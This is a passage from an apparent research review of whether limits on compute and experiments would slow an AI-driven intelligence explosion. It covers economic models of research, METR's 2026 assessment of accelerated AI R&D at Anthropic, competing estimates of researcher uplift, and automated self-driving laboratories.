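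Whitfill and Wu represent the gain from extrapolating from smaller experiments with a number, *x*. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as good as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000, and the compute for one full-size run is enough for 1,000 useful tests. A constant *x* speeds up research without changing the conditions for an explosion, but a steadily rising *x* would change them, because AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would in effect add experiments without adding chips.

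### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Some of the most important advances of the past decade would have looked modest in a small test. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older language models and compared them with modern ones at various sizes. They mainly compared the LSTM, a design that reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, it needed an estimated 77 times as much.

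Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. Two changes whose benefit depends on scale make up 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms. Switching to an early form of the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing model size against the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7. The other changes they counted, including better optimisers and activation functions, contributed a combined factor of about 2.6. They warn that researchers without enough compute might miss scale-dependent advances, and that some methods could make a small model worse but improve a large one.

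This supports the view that the relevant experiments are big ones, but Gundlach and colleagues reached their result with small experiments. Their Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards. They could see the Transformer's advantage growing because they tested several sizes and compared the slopes. A researcher who tested one small size would have seen only a moderate improvement.

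Slopes measured on small models can also be misleading. An influential 2020 study got the balance between model size and data wrong, partly because its models were too small. A better study in 2022 found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. However, Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI was forecasting how a chosen recipe would scale, which is easier than finding out whether an untried recipe will overtake it.

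The figures from Gundlach and colleagues are also uncertain. They rely on extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the same period. They also exclude the training of reasoning models, which became important after 2023. And a gain that depends on scale does not disappear when compute stops growing. A company limited to today's chips could still discover an invention as important as the Transformer and get its full benefit at today's scale. But it would lose the extra benefit that old inventions bring each time the scale increases, which past measurements have counted as new algorithmic progress.

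### Are factories a good guide?

Because there is so little data on AI companies, sceptics have used estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson reports these figures in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and argues that they exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research.

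He argues, in part, that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands or millions, a range in which nobody has tested the formula. The studies also count workers without measuring how good they are, so they can't show how much better workers would speed up progress. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee.

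Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but its managers eventually find a way to use the extra people. Davidson expects millions of fast AI researchers to reorganise in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they need experiments to find the best new way of working.

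Davidson's most important point is that *K* should measure experiments rather than the compute used to run them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so *K* grows even if the number of chips is fixed. Sceptics may object that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute and the world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments.

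That reply is weaker for a single company than for the world. A developer that raises its spending on one model from $1 million to $100 million can raise its research budget in proportion and keep running 500 tests at a thousandth of full size. Progress would then have kept its pace because the leading companies ran about as many relevant experiments as before, which is what the sceptic would expect.

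Davidson also notes that AI can improve by several routes, including better data, prompts and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Some of these need little compute. A bottleneck would have to block all of them, since researchers can switch to any route that is still open.

Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. Suppose trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company tomorrow. They could catch bugs before a run started, stop bad runs early, learn more from each result and speed up every piece of code. He thinks they would surely make progress more than ten times faster, and probably more than thirty times. This is an intuition, though he formed it partly in conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

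He estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which the bottleneck makes little difference until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40%. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year without new hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative. An explosion is less likely than not across this range, but even a 10% chance is far too high to treat the bottleneck as a guarantee of slow progress.

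### What would the formula have implied in 2012?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to the formula itself because it gives absurd results for the past. By his rough figures, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100 million times between 2012 and 2025, while research labour at the frontier grew perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the two are in balance now, ρ is −0.4, and labour grew 1,000 times, the formula gives labour a share of about 1% in 2012. Ten per cent more researchers would then have raised output by only 0.1%. This implies that good researchers were nearly useless in 2012, which few people who remember the field at that time would accept.

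The formula also treats the inputs symmetrically, so if *L* is fixed, unlimited compute runs into a ceiling too. With ρ = −0.4, a company that had today's staff and one abacus would have wrongly concluded that modern chips would speed up its work less than sixfold. If the elasticity is below 1, companies should also spend a shrinking share of their budgets on an input as it gets cheaper. Compute has become much cheaper, but AI companies have not cut its share.

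Davidson found this persuasive against the version with raw compute, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thinks the version with near-frontier experiments still holds. The number of those experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, so labour and experiments could have stayed roughly in balance, and companies have to keep spending more on compute just to run as many as before. Nobody at the abacus company would think the inputs were in balance, because its researchers would have nothing to do. AI companies today pay very high salaries and their researchers also ask for more compute, which suggests that both inputs are scarce now.

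Another of Greenblatt's thought experiments is harder to answer. Imagine a company with all of OpenAI's compute, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. It would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. If making researchers slower and less skilled reduces progress that much, it would be a strange coincidence for a similar improvement to add almost nothing. Davidson regards this as probably the best argument against the frontier-experiment version, though not a decisive one. A defender could reply that the slower company would have more compute than its researchers could use, and that OpenAI happens to be near the point where researchers can use all of it.

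The coincidence is less strange given that companies choose how much of each input to buy. They would buy more of whichever was in short supply, chips or researchers' labor, so they should end up near the balance point whatever ρ is. Greenblatt's argument still undermines the idea of a very low ceiling, such as a maximum speed-up of two or three times, because moderate changes in the quality and speed of researchers plausibly have a larger effect than that.

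Extra chips mostly help a company run more experiments at once, so none of this applies to the delay when experiments have to run one after another.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned these ideas into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Compute stays fixed throughout. They set ρ to 0, so research output has no hard ceiling.

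The jump in labour raises the pace of progress at once. In the Cobb–Douglas case, thinking 30 times faster multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they get in each other's way. Together, the two multiply it by about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have found the easy improvements.

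They assume that software had been doubling every three months, by a measure that counts better capabilities as well as lower costs. Eight times faster is a doubling every 11 days. The simulation then multiplies the length of each doubling by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) to get the length of the next. Here *r* is the return to research effort from Eth and Davidson's example, with a median of 1.2, and *p* is the gain from adding parallel labour, with a median of 0.3. At these medians, each of the first few doublings is about 3% shorter than the one before. But *r* falls steadily as software approaches the best that is physically possible, which they estimate is 6 to 16 factors of ten away. In the median case, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, and progress then slows.

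After many runs with different values, they estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, and three of them is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Half of that progress came from growing compute, so matching three years of it through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. In a variant where AI help builds up gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years in one rises to about 30%.

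The 60% depends much more on the initial jump than on the feedback loop. If software progress becomes eight times faster and stays at that speed, one year already brings four years of overall progress. The 20% requires progress to keep accelerating, so the assumption about ρ matters more. With ρ = −0.2, 900 times the labour multiplies research output by about 10 instead of 30, and labour's share of any further gain falls from 50% to 20%. If the other median values stay the same, each doubling then takes about 9% longer than the last. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because Davidson and Houlden had already reduced *r* to allow for fixed compute. But it shows that a mild bottleneck could allow one big jump in speed and still prevent an explosion.

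### What if AI automates only some of the work?

The simulation begins with research that AI can do from start to finish. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers the period before AI reaches that point. He objects to treating research labour as one quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students would be equivalent to Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides AI research into tasks that all have to get done. He defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can perform.

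A self-sustaining acceleration needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers, running on the same chips, must cover more and more tasks. Each has its own return, like *r*, and both returns must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency, based on the falling amount of compute needed for a fixed level of performance. When he varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases.

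Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. His sources' estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from about 9% to more than threefold. The 9% figure comes from the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, excluding those that depended on scale. If it were correct, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and the loop would die out quickly. But 9% is probably too low, because new inventions can also bring large gains at a fixed scale.

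Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that AI researchers run on but leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The 49% therefore applies only if experiments are never scarce, and a shortage would lower it. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and accounting for it fully could raise the figure. Since the efficiency return is so close to 1, even a modest shortage of experiments might determine whether self-improvement accelerates.

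### When only experiments count

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the opposite extreme from the Cobb–Douglas case. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and not at all on labour, which rules out a software explosion. The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Both compute and time horizon grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the paper's assumption, the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizon does too.

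In this model, compute is used both to train larger models and to run the experiments that improve algorithms. If the supply of experiments stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but each doubling would take longer than the last, no matter how many AI researchers were available.

Whitfill and colleagues chose the assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. The steady trends don't establish it, because staff numbers were also growing steadily. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI multiplied research labour by 900.

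The assumption predicts that if a company used AI to expand its research labour many times over while its compute kept growing at the old rate, its algorithms would improve no faster than before.

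## Is a shortage of experiments slowing AI research now?

AI companies already use most of their research computing power for experiments that help researchers find out how to train models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for such experiments and about 10% for final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu had assumed far less, one third of training compute every year, and their estimates are biased if the true ratio changed over time.

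Chinese developers have far less compute to experiment with. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If a company has a tenth of the compute and devotes the same share of it to experiments, it can run only a tenth as many experiments of a given size.

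None of this proves a shortage, because OpenAI would spend heavily on experiments whenever they were a good investment, whether or not its researchers had a queue of untested ideas. A better test is what happens to progress when researchers become much more productive while the supply of experiments keeps growing at its old rate. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic during 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

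METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

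In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

This is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

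Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that reading hard to sustain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This kind of index estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so adding models can change the scores of those already in it. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further gains hard to measure.

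METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors influenced the early part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the argument about experiments, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis. Anthropic also redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. In total, it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

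METR's conclusion still deserves considerable weight, because its team saw the redacted evidence and had not expected the result. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, for one, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. In April, the company said AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace, and by late September it reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

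If experiments had already set a hard limit on Anthropic's pace, more productive researchers could not have increased it. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the result rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear somewhat later, which he says was always the more plausible version of the bottleneck view.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

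METR's figure can also be read as evidence of a bottleneck. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. If so, something has offset most of that gain.

Cotra notes that AI progress depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so the whole increase had to come from algorithms. To double the total rate of progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of it, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. Cotra allows a wider range of two to three times, since the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

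The next step uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, research output rises only in proportion to the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Ideas also run out faster when progress is faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute made up for this and kept the pace steady. Hiring has not sped up since, so the uplift from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at the new speed. Cotra estimates that, after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed today is around ten, though it could be substantially more or less.

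Ten times the labour in this sense is worth more than ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. The chips run no faster, so a twelve-hour training run would seem to them to take five days.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve from internal models, which fits the estimate. But people are bad at judging their own speed. In an earlier METR study, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers had little experience with AI tools, but even experienced users cannot easily tell how long a task would have taken without help.

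An estimate based on code is much lower. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the uplift this implies if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. The simplest model gives an uplift of 2.8, the square root of eight.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would spend less time coding. To produce eight times the code, AI must then have sped up each hour of coding about 23-fold, which frees many hours for other work. If code can replace much of the thinking, researchers would spend most of their day coding, and a fivefold speed-up per hour would be enough to produce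 that much code.

A bigger worry is that AI may write more lines to do the same job, and that people may ask for tools they would never have bothered to build by hand. Kwa's rough correction for wordiness brings the uplift down to about two, and his central estimate is 2.5. That estimate leaves out help with tasks other than coding and predates Anthropic's latest models, so the October figure was probably higher, but it would have to be several times higher to match Cotra's.

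### Did the number of experiments grow too?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic had strong reason to increase it, because an extra chip becomes more valuable when researchers can write and test ideas faster.

Tadepalli uses a version of the formula from Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its research compute, progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same split to the 80% that METR credits to AI attributes 44% to AI itself and 36% to the additional experiments.

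METR's statement about training compute does not contradict this, because experiments use a separate part of the budget. Some Anthropic staff also describe compute as a bottleneck. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher from METR's interviews as being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Others describe trying far more ideas at once.

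This greatly changes the implied uplift. The table shows how much more productive researchers must be for algorithms to improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. "Old path" means experiment compute grows as it would have without AI's help.

| Assumption about experiments | Labour uplift if algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast | If they improve 3 times as fast |
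|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute on its old path, equal weights (Cotra) | 6.3 | 9 |
| Old path, Greenblatt's weights | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Old path, labour replaces experiments less easily (ρ = −0.4) | 11 | 22 |
| Experiment compute rises in step with labour (Tadepalli) | 2.5 | 3 |

The last row is the same for every value of ρ and is close to Kwa's estimate from code. If Tadepalli is right, the researchers had an uplift of roughly three and enough extra chips to use it. In that case Davidson's conclusion is too strong, because he assumes that only labour sped up. Experiments could be close to a strict bottleneck, and Anthropic would have avoided it by buying chips to run more of them.

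But Tadepalli's assumption requires a very large increase in compute. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. If Anthropic's experiment compute was already growing at that rate, it would have had to grow seven to nine times in a year to end up 2.5 to 3 times above its old path. If Anthropic divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, cancelling every final training run would have increased experiment compute by only about 11%. The rest of the increase had to come from new chips or from chips that serve paying customers, and Barlark reports that Tadepalli concedes such chips probably get more expensive the more a company wants. Experiment compute probably grew faster than before, but by less than Tadepalli assumes, which would put the uplift somewhere between three and ten.

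Whether AI or compute gets the credit depends partly on how causes are counted. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably attribute the chips' effect to AI. The question has some practical importance because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

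Where the chips come from matters more to the takeoff debate than what gets credit for the acceleration. AI labour can grow as fast as AI improves, but new chips have to be manufactured. If the acceleration depends on experiment compute growing along with labour, it can continue only as long as Anthropic can get more chips. METR's one-year outlook would be consistent with that, since a company can keep buying chips for a year.

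### Do other measurements show the same thing?

Evidence from OpenAI also suggests acceleration. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

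Ordinary scaling would have produced a slowdown. The usual scaling laws split loss into a floor no model can get below and a remainder that shrinks by a fixed percentage each time compute grows tenfold. If that percentage is 11%, a remainder of 1 falls to 0.89 after the first tenfold increase and to 0.79 after the second. The second improvement is smaller, though it takes ten times the compute.

The record does not separate better algorithms from larger training runs or better data, so "seven times faster" does not mean that research became seven times faster. It is still some evidence against the view that only near-frontier experiments count. Full-size tests take the most compute in pretraining, so a shortage of them should slow progress most there. OpenAI considers it conceivable that AI will bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

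Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is sceptical of the curves people draw from such progress. Forecasters often convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon and then extend the line. Naam compares these estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement, the ratios are 111 and 114. The gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

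This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as a sample of real research. It also makes a rising index weaker evidence of rising uplift, because a model can gain many points and still fail at the messy tasks that take up most of a researcher's week. It casts less doubt on Cotra's figure, which she derived from the speed of progress, not the length of tasks. METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, so the doubling it found and Naam's slower curve can both be correct.

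AI progress may also speed up without the acceleration sustaining itself. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each additional point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated the actual effect at 9%. Over ten points, a 9% effect multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with the required factor of 4. Better AI would still speed up research at 9%, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of gaining further points.

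They published this two months before METR's report, which gives some reason to raise the 9%. Davidson was surprised by how much additional research labour a moderate rise in the index had produced. If the uplift at Anthropic really is tenfold, it works out to 9% per point if the index rose 27 points, and 15% if it rose 16. These figures cover only the uplift to researchers, so research productivity rises by less if experiments limit what researchers can do with it.

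Davidson is now much more inclined to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. He still thinks the explosion may or may not happen. Some of the recent progress came because AI was easier to improve than people had thought, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a company can exhaust such easy gains.

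### Who chooses the next experiment?

Choosing better experiments has much the same effect as having more of them, and Anthropic has tested whether its models can choose well. *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments in real research sessions, recorded between January and March 2026, when a researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

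Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% overall. A company would not hand over its research decisions on that record, but a researcher could usefully ask a model for a second opinion before starting an expensive run.

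The models do much better when someone else has set the goal and results come back quickly. Claude Opus 4 made the code that trains a small model run about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week closing about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the problem with small experiments that Gundlach and colleagues warned about.

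Anthropic also describes an "explosion" of new ideas and tools, far more than it can pursue. An experimental bottleneck could explain this, but so could a shortage of people's attention. The bottleneck Anthropic names is human review of code, which became a limit once Claude was writing most of the code. This follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole process can get. If AI makes half of a job instantaneous and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets only twice as fast.

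The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the human limits to last. He argues that people can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but must still do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release new versions moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. METR's doubling is some evidence against applying this to AI research, because it measures the resulting models rather than how busy the researchers were. But Narayanan's argument offers another explanation for the gap between labour uplift and overall progress, since waiting for people would slow research just as waiting for experiments does. Cotra's formula cannot be used to distinguish the two kinds of delay.

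### What would settle it?

The most useful missing number is how fast experiment compute has grown inside each company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their compute. Yearly data on compute allocation going back to 2024 would show whether Anthropic's experiment compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli assumes, or stayed on its earlier trend, as Cotra assumes.

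Better data on how researchers spend their time would also help, and an employer could collect it with a survey. Kwa points out that if Anthropic's staff still code for about half the day, code and other research work substitute for each other about as easily as in the Cobb–Douglas case. If they code much less than before, the other work is holding them back.

Historical data cannot fully separate the causes of progress, however, because companies add staff, chips and better AI at the same time. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that experts disagree wildly about whether limited compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas will stop the feedback loop. They propose, as do Cunningham and colleagues, that companies test this directly by randomly varying the labour and compute of research teams and comparing how much progress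 the teams make.

METR has tested one half of such an experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot. Because it compared two AI models, the uplift over working without AI should be larger.

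A company could combine this with different compute budgets. Suppose the newer model triples a researcher's effective labour, and some teams get ten times as much compute as others. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the newer model speeds up every team by 73%. If labour replaces experiments less easily, with ρ at −0.4, it speeds up small-budget teams by 63% and large-budget teams by 108%. A reasonable number of teams could be enough to detect a gap that large. Doubling the staff of some teams instead would barely distinguish the two cases, because it raises output by 41% in one and 38% in the other.

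Running it would be difficult. Teams in the same company share code and results, so a discovery by a well-supplied team would soon help the teams it was being compared with. Progress on open-ended research is hard to score within a few months. Companies would also have to withhold chips from some of their best researchers during a race in which those chips are very valuable. They could start with short, self-contained problems such as METR's script, but small experiments work best on such problems, so the result would probably understate the bottleneck at the frontier.

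## How quickly can physical experiments be automated?

An AI company can improve its algorithms, its training data and the code that runs on its chips without physical experiments. The software explosion that Davidson and Houlden simulated requires only these kinds of improvements. Physical experiments start to matter when further gains depend on better chips, new sources of energy or capable robots. They also matter for any ability that depends on facts nobody has measured yet, such as whether a particular molecule is toxic.

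Better chips contribute most directly to self-improvement. AI chips lose most of their energy moving data between memory and logic circuits. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of how well AI models find new materials for chips, estimates that stacking memory and logic could cut the energy used per bit by a factor of 10 to 100. But stacked chips overheat because their insulating layers conduct heat badly, and somebody has to make and test a better insulator before a chip maker can use it. The American government is funding this kind of work. SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, will lead a project on AI-driven discovery of catalysts and help with eight others, including multi-year collaborations on microelectronics and fusion energy.

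### How a self-driving laboratory works

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of automated experiments. Suppose a chemist wants the brightest possible dye. The software starts with a model that predicts how bright each recipe will be and how uncertain that prediction is. It picks some recipes that look promising and some that are uncertain enough to be worth checking, then turns them into instructions for the equipment. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model and picks again. Many laboratories now use language models to write the instructions, which saves programming but makes the language models' mistakes more serious, because a wrong command can break a machine.

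This can save time in two ways, one of which is by reducing the number of experiments needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure that saving. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the numbers of experiments two strategies need to reach the same goal, so a laboratory that needs 20 experiments where a simpler strategy needs 100 has a factor of 5. The enhancement factor compares how good the results are after the same number of experiments.

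The other way is to do the experiments faster, which can mean higher throughput or lower latency. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory finishes per day. Latency is the time from choosing a round of experiments to having its results. If *N* experiments run side by side and each takes *T* days, throughput is *N*/*T* but latency is still *T*. For a two-day test, a laboratory with ten ovens finishes five tests a day, and one with a thousand ovens finishes 500. But if the work needs twenty rounds, each planned from the results of the last, both laboratories take forty days.

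Robots mostly raise *N*. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves between a chemical reactor and an analysis instrument and cleans the reactor between runs. Its products were as pure as a human chemist's. From their timings, they estimate that one robot with several reactors could complete 12 times as many reactions a week as a person in industry. Each reaction takes as long as before. Working all 168 hours of the week, instead of a person's 40 or so, accounts for a factor of about four, and the extra reactors account for the remaining factor of about three.

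### Powders, proteins and quantum dots

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them in one of four furnaces and measured the product with X-rays. When less than half of the product was the target, a second program used the reactions observed so far to suggest a better recipe.

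The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 36 of its targets. Thirty of those came from recipes based on the literature, so the feedback loop added only six.

The furnaces determine how long each experiment takes. They warm up at 2 °C a minute to 300 °C, then at about 15 °C a minute to the final temperature, which they hold for four hours. At a final temperature of 1,000 °C, this takes about seven hours before the samples begin to cool. A fifth furnace would raise throughput by up to a quarter, but each sample would still need the same seven hours. The laboratory could not simply heat for less time, because many reactions were already too slow. Of the 17 targets it clearly failed to make, 11 involved such reactions, and people later made two of these by grinding the products again and heating them to higher temperatures.

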